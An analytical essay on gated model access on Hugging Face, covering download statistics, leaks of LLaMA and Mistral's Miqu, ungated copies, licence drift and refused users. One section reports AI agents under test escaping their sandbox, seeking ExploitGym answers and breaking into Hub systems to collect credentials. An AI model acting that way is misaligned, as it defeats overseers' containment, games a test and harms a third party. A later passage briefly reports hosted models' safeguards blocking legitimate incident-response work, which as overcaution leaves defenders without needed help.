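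The figures on gating come from a smaller sample, the 200 most downloaded models of each week. These 2,875 models made up 49.6% of downloads. Annotators recorded whether users had to accept conditions or give information before downloading each one. Models whose users only had to accept conditions accounted for 1.0% of the sample's downloads in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Models whose users also had to give information accounted for another 1.2% in 2025, for a total of 3.6%.

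Longpre and colleagues write that gating is on the rise. They compare 2025 with all earlier years combined, including the years up to 2022, when gated models had almost no downloads. By that measure, the share of models with conditions alone grew 1.2-fold, and the share that also collect information grew 1.7-fold. But the conditions-only share, the larger of the two, fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. Gating clearly spread after 2022, but it is much less clear that it was still spreading in 2025. The data end before Google released Gemma 4 without a gate.

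The sample probably misses the most selective gates, because a model that only fifty laboratories may download will never be among the 200 most popular of the week. The annotators also recorded what users had to submit, but not who approved the requests. A request form may ask for an employer's name even when every request is approved, so these figures can't separate automatic from manual approval.

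### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of a gated model was of Meta's first LLaMA model, for which Meta took applications in February 2023 through its own form rather than a gate on the Hub. About a week later, a user on the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a small file that let people download the model from one another's computers without a central server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. A researcher who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones told The Verge that they matched. Other people soon put the files on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

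Meta said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its decision to share the model with researchers. It would not tell The Verge where the leak came from. An approved researcher may have passed on the files, which would be a failure of vetting, or someone may have obtained them without approval, which would be a failure of security. A developer would need different measures to prevent each.

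It is also hard to judge how selective Meta was. In a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread widely. The number of approved users matters a great deal.

Suppose each approved user leaks the weights with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *N* users leaks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table gives this chance for two values of *p*, both invented for illustration.

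| Approved users | One user in 1,000 leaks (*p* = 0.001) | One user in 10,000 leaks (*p* = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If vetting makes users ten times less likely to leak, a developer can admit about ten times as many for the same risk. But a group of 100,000 can't keep a secret, even if its members are very trustworthy. The chance that a user leaks, *p*, also depends on how long the developer needs to prevent a leak. A developer that needs twelve days before a public release, as Stability AI did, runs a smaller risk than one that wants to contain a model for years.

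Real users' risks of a leak are not independent. If fifty people keep the files on one badly protected university server, a single theft could expose all their copies. The calculation is also too optimistic when approval is automatic, because someone who intends to leak the model can sign up.

### Ungated copies on the Hub

People can get many gated models without a leak. Meta's Llama 2 licence allowed users to pass on the weights, and the Hub itself hosts ungated copies of gated models. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user was waiting for Meta to approve requests for several Llama models. Someone suggested Unsloth's ungated versions, and the user said they would use those for now. Unsloth's copy of FLUX.2 dev is also ungated.

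People usually make such copies for practical reasons, often to quantize the model, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory and runs on a cheaper computer. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models, LM Studio Community, Comfy and MLX Community, had over 22% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models created in that same period.

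That 22% includes everything these groups repackage, whether or not the original had a gate, so it doesn't measure how many people avoid gates. A more informative figure from the study's ranking is the 1.0% of recent downloads that went to a single converted copy of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, although the ranking doesn't show whether that copy had its own gate.

Ungated copies remove most of a gate's benefit to the developer, whatever the copies are for. To prevent them, a developer would have to forbid redistribution in the licence and repeatedly have copies taken down.

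### Whether the terms survive

Even people who got a model properly often drop its terms when they build something with it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models on the Hub. They analysed the code to confirm that each program called the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. Then they compared the model's licence with the program's.

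The model's licence conflicted with the program's in 35.5% of about 362,000 pairings. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI models, which often restricts what people may use the model for, and the program had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the programs that used a model under an AI-specific licence kept that licence's obligations.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate is 3.2% under the compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% under the rules from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these rules, which were made for ordinary software, overlook the special terms in AI licences. In particular, many AI licences require anyone who builds on the model to include the original terms.

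That is a fair criticism, but their own count is probably too high. Many of these programs presumably download the model from the Hub when run, rather than contain the weights. The programmer can then offer the code under a permissive licence without offering Llama under one. Whoever runs the program may still have to request access from Meta.

A comparison between models avoids this difficulty, since a retrained model usually contains the original weights in altered form. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how licences changed between models on the Hub and the models people derived from them. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. People also tended to replace Llama-family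 licences. Someone who downloads one of these derived models sees a permissive label and may never learn that other terms apply.

Neither group of researchers compared gated with ungated models, so their work doesn't show whether people who clicked "Agree" are more likely to keep the terms than people who downloaded an ungated model with the same licence. If they aren't, automatic approval does little to make users take a licence seriously, though the developer still gets their email addresses.

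### Tracing leaks and removing copies

Mistral, a French AI company, traced a leak to its source. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar 70-billion-parameter model on the Hub, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The model scored so well on tests that people began to guess where it came from. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat.

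Mensch also said the leaked file was watermarked, meaning it contained a hidden mark of its origin. If Mistral had given each customer a different mark, the file would have identified the customer, but Mensch did not explain how the company found the source. Mistral had given the model to only "a few selected customers", so it had a short list of suspects in any case. Mensch left a comment on the Hub page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but Mistral did not demand that anyone take the model down, and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

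The case is encouraging for developers who give weights to a small group they know, but a leak through an ordinary gate on the Hub would be harder to trace. Every approved user downloads the same files, so a leaked copy doesn't identify the account it came from. Authors can export a record of when people requested access, but it doesn't show when they downloaded the files. With automatic approval, the list may also be very long.

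Meta responded publicly to the LLaMA leak by pursuing copies. In a takedown notice dated 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl on copyright grounds. The company that wrote the notice for Meta said that most or all of the repository's copies infringed in the same way, and GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in its network. The notice identifies the repository by its web address, which anyone could have found without a list of approved applicants. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights. These measures made LLaMA harder to find on two large websites, but the torrent did not depend on either site.

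Meta has also acted against altered versions of its later models. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the company sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project in May 2026 about models derived from Llama. Heretic removed them from every repository under its control. A licence can therefore have some effect after release, at least against a project that can be identified and contacted. But the licence would apply equally to an ungated model, and Meta could have found Heretic's models by searching for them.

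There is no evidence in any of these cases that a gate's access record identified a leaker or helped enforce a licence. Companies may use their records privately, for instance by writing to a user's employer, and such cases would be hard to find. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives, so a researcher could check how many concern gated models and whether any cite an access record.

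### The July 2026 intrusion

A gate also depends on the security of the Hub. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. Without requesting access to anything, they used a malicious dataset to run their own code on the machines that process datasets for the Hub, and collected internal passwords and keys from there.

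Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Hugging Face did not say there whether they were gated, but it said that no customer's models were affected, so there is no evidence that the agents obtained gated weights.

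The intrusion is still a warning for anyone who relies on a gate for security, because an attacker inside the Hub's systems may be able to bypass the gate however carefully the author vets applicants. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Someone who steals a token may be able to download the same gated files as its owner, and the Hub would attribute those downloads to the owner.

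### Delayed and refused users

Most of what is known about how gating hurts users comes from people who complained. The user who turned to Unsloth's copies had asked for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models "a while ago", then tried Meta's website, which returned an error. Another forum member mentioned two people on Discord who had similar trouble. Meta had turned down one, who lived in the EU, and the other was still waiting.

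In *Cannot download models*, another user listed four requests from the same January. Meta had rejected the ones for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, and the one for Llama 3.3 was pending. The user evidently didn't know why they had been rejected and asked, "Am I too smelly?" Rejected users can't apply again on the Hub, so this user would have had to persuade Meta to reopen the requests.

A user can also have permission on Meta's website but not on the Hub, as in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*. Another forum member replied that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene, and that Meta's employees had reached a different decision this time. Another possible explanation is that the user had different email addresses on the two sites.

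These anecdotes can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. *When Models Meet Users* counted 85 discussions about permissions, which shows that the problem is common enough for people to discuss, but not what share of applicants had it. Calculating that share would require the number of requests that each model author accepted, rejected or left pending. Authors who approve requests manually already have these numbers and could publish them without naming applicants. Waiting times and refusals by country would be especially useful, because they would show whether a gate is slow for everyone or closed to particular groups.

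The harm from a delay depends on what the user needs the model for. A student can probably wait two days, but a security team in the middle of an attack may not be able to. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried Anthropic's hosted models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable model ready before an incident. A team without one could start downloading a gated model immediately if approval is automatic, but might have to wait for the author's reply if approval is manual.

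Ungated copies make a refusal matter less. If the licence allows redistribution, a refused applicant can often find the same model elsewhere on the Hub, even if the developer had a good reason to refuse them. They have to trust that the person who posted the copy hasn't changed anything besides removing the gate.
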